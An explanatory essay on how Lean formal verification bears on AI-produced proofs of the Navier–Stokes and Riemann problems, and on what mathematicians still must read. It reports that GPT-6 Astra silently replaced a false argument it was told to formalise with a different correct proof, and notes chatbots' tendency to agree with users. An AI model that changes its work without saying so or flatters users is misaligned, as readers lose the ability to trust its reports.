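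In Lean, a person or AI system writes a statement in exact code and then a proof of it. Lean turns the proof into a complete derivation, and a small program called the kernel accepts the derivation only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The rest of Lean and the writer of the proof don't have to be reliable, because the kernel rejects a bad derivation from any source.

The kernel is software and could have a bug, so programmers have written several versions in different languages. As Goldman argued about experts, agreement between the versions is strong evidence to the extent that their mistakes are independent, and two teams working in two languages are unlikely to make the same mistake.

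Even a perfect kernel leaves two things for people to check. An author can write "sorry" in place of a missing step, or declare any claim an axiom and derive the theorem from it. This is easy to detect because Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms, so any other axiom in the list is a reason to look closer.

People must also check that the formal statement means what the author claims. In May 2025, *MENTA v6* (González, 2025) announced a formal proof, "verified without sorry", that a certain condition was equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. A reader soon pointed to lines in the code that labelled its zeta function, the function the hypothesis is about, as a stub, which is a placeholder to be replaced later. The kernel can correctly approve a theorem about a placeholder, but that theorem is not about Riemann's function.

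For the real hypothesis, people had written the statement before anyone had a proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how they defined the zeta function and stated the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean. In English, Mathlib's statement says that for every complex number s, if

- the zeta function is zero at s,
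- s is not one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, and
- s is not 1,

then the real part of s is 1/2. The last condition is there because the zeta function has no finite value at 1, while Lean requires every function to have some value everywhere. A mathematician who doesn't know Lean can learn to read this statement in an afternoon, though she must also check the definitions it relies on. That work stays the same whether the proof is ten lines long or ten million.

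### The Navier–Stokes equations with an outside force

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), posted on 8 September, announced that about 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model had worked together to solve the problem in 88 hours. A second model, GPT-6 Astra, then wrote and verified the formal proof in another 17 hours. OpenAI published a 166-page paper and the Lean files, and said it didn't intend to claim the prize.

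The equations apply Newton's law of motion to a fluid:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u − νΔu + ∇p = f.

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity and f is any outside force. A further equation is the condition that the fluid can't be compressed. The Clay Institute asked for a proof of any one of four statements.

| Statement | Where the fluid is | Outside force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
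| A | All of space | None | Every smooth flow stays smooth for ever |
| B | A box that repeats in all directions | None | Every smooth flow stays smooth for ever |
| C | All of space | A smooth one | Some smooth flow breaks down |
| D | A box that repeats in all directions | A smooth one | Some smooth flow breaks down |

OpenAI's agents proved C, and D follows from it. Statement A allows no outside force, so it could still be true. According to Scientific American, "The Clay problem, as written, is solved." But many experts had imagined a fluid with no outside force, and it is unclear whether anyone can extend the method to that case, because the method depends on the force.

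The main theorem of OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* is about a fluid that starts at rest. For every positive viscosity, some smooth force, confined to a limited region of space and time, makes the fluid's maximum speed grow without limit as time t approaches 1, while its total kinetic energy stays bounded.

Any flow satisfies the equation for some force f, because f can be defined as whatever the left side equals for that flow. The hard part is finding a flow whose speed becomes infinite while f stays smooth, so that the fluid's own motion causes the breakdown rather than an infinite force. The separate terms on the left side do become infinite, so they have to cancel almost perfectly.

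The flow is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches along its axis. If τ is the time left before the breakdown, the core's radius shrinks like τ^(1/2) and its height like τ^(1/2 − h), while its highest speed grows like τ^(−1/2 − h), where h is a fixed number below 1/100. If h is 0.005 and τ falls by a factor of 10,000, the speed rises by a factor of about 105, so each cubic centimetre of the core carries about 11,000 times as much energy. But the core's volume falls by a factor of about 955,000, so its total energy falls to about 1/87 of what it was.

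This core leaves a mismatch in the ring of fluid around it, where the force needed to balance the equation would become infinite. The construction therefore adds a series of ripples to the ring. They draw energy from the surrounding flow, and the momentum they carry cancels the infinite part of the mismatch. Further corrections make the rest smooth.

### What mathematicians have learned from the paper

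A few weeks after the announcement, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* asked mathematicians what they had learned from the proof. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very hard to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said that "the paper is not written for humans". It doesn't explain which parts are important, which are routine, or how one idea feeds into another. He thought it could still help the field after serious rewriting. Both judgements came early and may change as people work through the paper.

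The paper does offer some explanation in its first pages, which describe the vortex and the ripples in ordinary physical terms and give reasons for some choices. For example, the top and bottom halves of the vortex differ slightly because nothing would amplify the ripples near the middle of a perfectly symmetrical one. A reader who understands this can say what would go wrong with a symmetrical design, much as a grandmaster can say what goes wrong if the pawn is on h7. But most of the 166 pages consist of estimates, and she has little to help her tell the essential estimates from the rest.

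Mathematicians accept the theorem anyway. Gómez-Serrano told NPR that the Lean files had compiled as expected and that, on that basis, the community seemed to agree the proof was correct. Their confidence comes from an independent check and depends little on how plausible or readable they found the paper.

### A formal proof of something slightly different

That check covers less than many people assumed. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* that Lean had not verified the 166 pages. A reader could easily conclude that it had, because OpenAI introduces the files in *NavierStokesAndEuler*, its public Lean collection, as formalisations of the results in its papers.

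They begin with a cubic formula:

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1.

GPT-6 Astra was given a wrong argument for a true claim, that p(x) is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument was that p(x) factors as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and neither factor is negative, so the product isn't either. But at x = 0, p(x) is 1 and this factorisation gives −1, and the factor x − 1 is also negative there. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), which is never negative when x is at least −1 because the square can't be negative and x + 1 isn't negative in that range.

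They asked the model to write the false argument in Lean, as code that would compile. The model instead found the right factorisation and returned a correct formal proof, without saying that it had changed the argument. Someone who saw only the false argument and was told that Lean had accepted a translation of it would have believed it.

This happens because the task doesn't test whether the formal proof follows the written one. The AI system receives a formal statement and a written proof, and it revises its formal proof until Lean accepts it. If the written proof is wrong, the system can succeed only by departing from it.

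OpenAI's paper contains similar departures. One step in its proof is to undo an operation that measures how fast a function F changes in one fixed direction. F is a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k, and undoing the operation can multiply a wave's size by roughly |k|, the distance of k from zero. The result is finite only if the waves shrink fast enough as |k| grows. Each time F can be differentiated, its waves are guaranteed to shrink by another factor of |k|.

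The paper assumes control of four more derivatives of F than it needs in the answer. The waves then shrink like 1/|k|⁴, or 1/|k|³ once the operation has been undone. The number of pairs at a distance of about r from zero is proportional to r, so they contribute about r × 1/r³ = 1/r², and the sum over all r is finite. With only three extra derivatives, they would contribute about 1/r, and the sum would be infinite.

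The nearest theorem in the Lean files assumes five extra derivatives. Its proof makes the waves shrink faster than necessary, which weakens the bound. For a wave with 1,000 times the basic frequency, the fifth derivative is about 1,000 times as large as the fourth, so the Lean bound is about 1,000 times as loose, apart from constants.

In this case the mismatch looks harmless. The paper's argument for four derivatives is short enough to check by hand, and it holds up. All the functions can be differentiated any number of times, so the formal proof can use one more derivative. But a mathematician who wanted to use the sharper bound would have to check it herself, because Lean has verified only the weaker one.

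A second, larger mismatch is in the part of the proof that shows two solutions must be identical. The paper and the Lean files bound the same quantity by different methods and reach bounds that are hard to compare. Bastounis and colleagues also show GPT-6 Astra agreeing that both passages were mistranslated. This is weak evidence, because they told the model their concern before asking, and chatbots tend to agree with their users. Their own line-by-line comparison of the paper with the code is much stronger evidence.

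They explicitly make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean files do contain a solution to the problem, just not the one in the paper. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, a program has checked the Lean proof but nobody has read it through, and mathematicians are trying to read a written proof that no program has checked.

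Translating the Lean proof back into English wouldn't solve the problem, because somebody would then have to confirm that the English matched the code. Bastounis and colleagues argue that no program can do this for every text, because removing all the ambiguities of ordinary mathematical language is, in general, harder than the halting problem. That is the task of deciding whether a given program will ever stop, which no computer can do for every program. Their result concerns the worst case, so a careful author could still match one particular paper to its code. She could state each lemma in Lean exactly as it appears in the paper, and readers would then need to compare only the statements, though her informal reasons would remain unchecked.

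### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function begins as a simple sum, 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ and so on, which mathematicians extend to complex numbers. The points where it equals zero determine how far the primes deviate from their average spacing. There are about 1.5 × 10²⁸ primes below 10³⁰. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, a standard formula for that number is off by less than 3 × 10¹⁵, or about one part in five trillion.

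On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note on his website. He wrote that he believed he had found a proof while working with the company's model Claude. The method also proved a generalised version, and he linked to a complete formal proof in Lean. According to Hindustan Times, he released no ordinary paper because the only full draft, written by a machine, ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take 34 years to read at twenty pages a day.

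The note outlines the idea, which is to adapt a method of Sergei Stepanov's. In 1969 he used it to find a new proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. The method uses derivatives, which whole numbers don't have. Alpöge says he found a substitute, a long chain of mathematical transformations called theta lifts, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he admitted limited mastery of some of the mathematics. In a footnote, he warns that his account of the parts Claude worked out, which he took from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". He also wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end.

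In any earlier decade, mathematicians would have had good reason to ignore this, because many people have claimed to prove the Riemann hypothesis and this author said that he didn't fully understand his own argument. The Lean files gave them a reason to take it seriously.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement expressing "full confidence" in the proof and certifying that both the theorem's statement and its proof were correct (Mint, 2026). They had run the proof through Lean's official kernel and several other checkers. Two of these, con-leche and con-ron, have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. The communities also worked from an exported copy that contained no runnable code, in case the original files included something malicious that could interfere with the check.

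Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published his own tests of the proof. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), a Japanese report, gives the details. The proof has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. A person reading one line every five seconds for eight hours a day would need more than eight years to finish. The checker nanoda took under 28 minutes, and con-leche took just over three. In another checker, five files hit a limit on the number of steps but passed when Sutherland raised it.

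He also checked the parts that a kernel cannot settle. The theorem is the one Loeffler and Stoll had put into Mathlib, and the proof depends only on the three standard axioms. He then tried using the theorem to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. This is a good test of the definitions, because a theorem about the wrong function would probably not imply those statements.

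Understanding AI concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers have bugs that nobody has noticed. This assumes that the statement is correct and that the three axioms don't contradict each other, but many mathematicians have relied on both the statement and the axioms for years.

unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), a Hong Kong report, explains that the certified theorem on the generalised Riemann hypothesis covers only the Dirichlet L-functions, one important family of the functions to which mathematicians have extended the hypothesis. It adds that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has released a draft to help his colleagues follow the methods. On 22 November the Clay Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before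 it considers awarding the prize.

### Masullo's separate draft

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced that another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had also written a proof. Masullo wrote the roughly 900-page proof without AI. Understanding AI reports that he had shown it to other mathematicians months earlier and that they were still working through it.

It may seem that the Lean certificate makes Masullo's draft more credible, since the conclusion is now known to be true. It does so only slightly, for the same reason that the false factorisation was no better for having a true conclusion. A correct proof requires a true theorem, so a reader who learns that the theorem is true should divide her earlier probability that the proof is correct by her earlier probability that the theorem is true:

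P(proof correct | theorem true) = P(proof correct) / P(theorem true).

Suppose a mathematician was 99 per cent sure of the Riemann hypothesis and gave Masullo's draft a 30 per cent chance of being right. The certificate would raise that chance to 30.3 per cent. If she was only 50 per cent sure that the Navier–Stokes equations could break down, and gave OpenAI's written proof a 30 per cent chance of being right, the Navier–Stokes certificate would raise that chance to 60 per cent. A formal proof therefore raises confidence in a separate written argument more when the conclusion was in doubt beforehand, but it cannot replace reading the argument in either case.

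The two machine proofs leave mathematicians with different work to do.

| | Navier–Stokes | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| What there is to read | A 166-page paper | A four-page note, and an unreleased machine draft of over 250,000 pages |
| Formal proof | Lean files that GPT-6 Astra wrote | 17.4 million lines of Lean |
| Is the theorem itself certified? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the certificate cover the written argument? | No, in at least two places | There is no full written argument yet |
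| What is still missing | A check of the paper's own steps, and a clearer account of its ideas | An account that a person can read |

A reader of the Navier–Stokes paper may think that Lean has verified one lemma when it has verified a different one. This mistake is unlikely with Alpöge's proof because it has hardly any text for a reader to trust.

### Is it enough to know that a theorem is true?

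The certificate alone is enough for some purposes. Mathematicians have proved many results on the condition that the generalised Riemann hypothesis holds, and the certificate removes that condition wherever the Dirichlet version is enough. For example, a quick test can show that a number is not prime, and it can be repeated with different starting values. If the hypothesis holds, a number n that passes with every starting value up to 2(log n)² must be prime. For a 600-digit number, this means about 3.8 million values, which a computer can manage. Anyone can now rely on this result without understanding theta lifts.

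Other uses of a proof require understanding how it works. To find out whether a fluid can break down without an outside force, a mathematician has to know what the force does in OpenAI's construction and whether anything else could do the same. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, said in a March interview quoted by Understanding AI that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because solving them should require a new type of mathematics. If Alpöge's proof contains a new type of mathematics, people will have to find it in 17 million lines before they can use it.

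Tao and 24 other Fields medallists had objected to the companies' approach on 11 September, three days after OpenAI's announcement. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* quotes their statement that solving problems "is only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal of understanding. A famous problem used to be a good proxy because, in practice, nobody could solve one without new ideas. The medallists think this stops being true once companies use such problems to measure their models. Training on human approval has a similar weakness, because a model can raise its approval rate without becoming more accurate.

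The medallists also worry about what happens after a problem is solved. According to a Chinese report, 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), they say mathematicians lecture on a new result, discuss it and simplify it until students can learn it from a textbook, and some ideas take decades or centuries to become widely used tools. They say the companies were announcing results too quickly for this, often without giving proper credit to earlier work. Vanguardia's *Alertan 25 ganadores de la Medalla Fields* reports that they still expect AI to improve and speed up research, depending on what its developers decide to do.

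OpenAI's announcement supports part of this complaint. The company wrote that it had launched the effort to evaluate its new model and was publishing to report progress in AI, though it also said it wanted to empower scientists. In October, as Understanding AI reports, OpenAI released 706 more results at once, far more than mathematicians could absorb quickly. Later that month it announced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, a part of physics with its own Millennium Prize, but kept the 1,147 pages private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with them. At a meeting in London on 29 October, Kevin Buzzard said that the laboratories were doing only one part of the job.

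Timothy Nguyen, a Google DeepMind researcher speaking for himself, answered the medallists in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding has always changed. Mathematicians already accept the theorem classifying the finite simple groups, though its proof covers thousands of pages and no individual can fully absorb it. He expects groups of mathematicians to interpret the work of AI systems in the same way.

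The comparison is fair about length, but when mathematicians finished the classification, each part had an author who understood it and could answer questions about it. When Alpöge released his proof, nobody could do this for the parts that Claude had worked out. People may well understand those parts later. Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument greatly, and he intends to write it up properly.

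A certificate can also help mathematicians untangle a difficult proof. This may take months, and a mathematician who knows that the theorem is true can start without fearing that the work will end at a false step. A proof produced quickly can still have a readable account. In August Anthropic had described a smaller result about the zeta function, for which Claude wrote a paper, two of the company's mathematicians examined it, and a colleague worked with Claude on a Lean version.

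### When good writing stops being a sign of good mathematics

Before they had Lean, mathematicians used rougher signs, such as the quality of the writing, to decide which proofs deserved their time. Tao told Live Science, before either proof appeared, that terrible mathematicians used to be terrible mathematical writers too, and would emphasise the wrong things. "But AI has broken that signal," he said, because the systems always look convincing, whether or not they are right.

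Suppose that 80 per cent of sound papers are well written and only 10 per cent of unsound ones are. Finding that a paper is well written then multiplies the odds that it is sound by eight. If AI systems improve the writing in unsound papers until 70 per cent of them are well written, the same finding multiplies the odds by only 80/70, or about 1.1.

The Navier–Stokes paper shows that judging a proof by its writing can also lead a referee to dismiss a correct result. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, a rival of OpenAI's on the problem, called it "a terribly written paper", but its main theorem is right.

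Tao thought that making AI systems write their proofs in a formally verified language would, in principle, solve most of this problem. It does solve it for theorems, but no program can check whether a proof emphasises the right things. Mathematicians look for the reasons behind a theorem in the prose around it. They have to judge that prose by reading it themselves, and this is where an AI system's fluency can most easily mislead them.

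### Why other explanations have no such checker

Lean can verify 17 million lines because they are a deduction from three axioms. No later discovery can make a valid step in a deduction invalid. But a reasonable inference to the best explanation can become unreasonable when somebody thinks of a better explanation, even if none of the original evidence has changed.

A program could have verified Le Verrier's calculation that a planet of a certain mass and orbit would advance Mercury's perihelion by 38 arcseconds a century. The calculation was sound, but he went wrong in inferring that the planet existed because it would explain the motion. No rule of logic permits that inference. To formalise it, he would have had to add the premise that no other explanation was available, and the program would have accepted that premise without checking whether it was true.

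Most explanations also use words that have no exact definition. Mathematicians could compare Alpöge's theorem with a statement that Loeffler and Stoll had already written in code. Nobody has written such a statement for "high rent closed the shop" or "the new method makes language models less biased", and two people who tried would probably write different ones.

Certifying a theorem about fluid equations does not certify an explanation of how water behaves. The Navier–Stokes equations treat a fluid as continuous, while real water consists of molecules and can't move infinitely fast. The theorem shows that the equations stop describing a fluid under certain conditions, but someone has to run an experiment to learn what a real fluid does near those conditions.

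Programs can still check parts of an ordinary explanation, such as the arithmetic in an engineer's report on a cracked wall. If the engineer claims that the house has sunk two centimetres because the clay beneath it dried out, a program can confirm that clay of the reported depth would shrink that much as it dried, but somebody has to dig to find out whether there is any clay.
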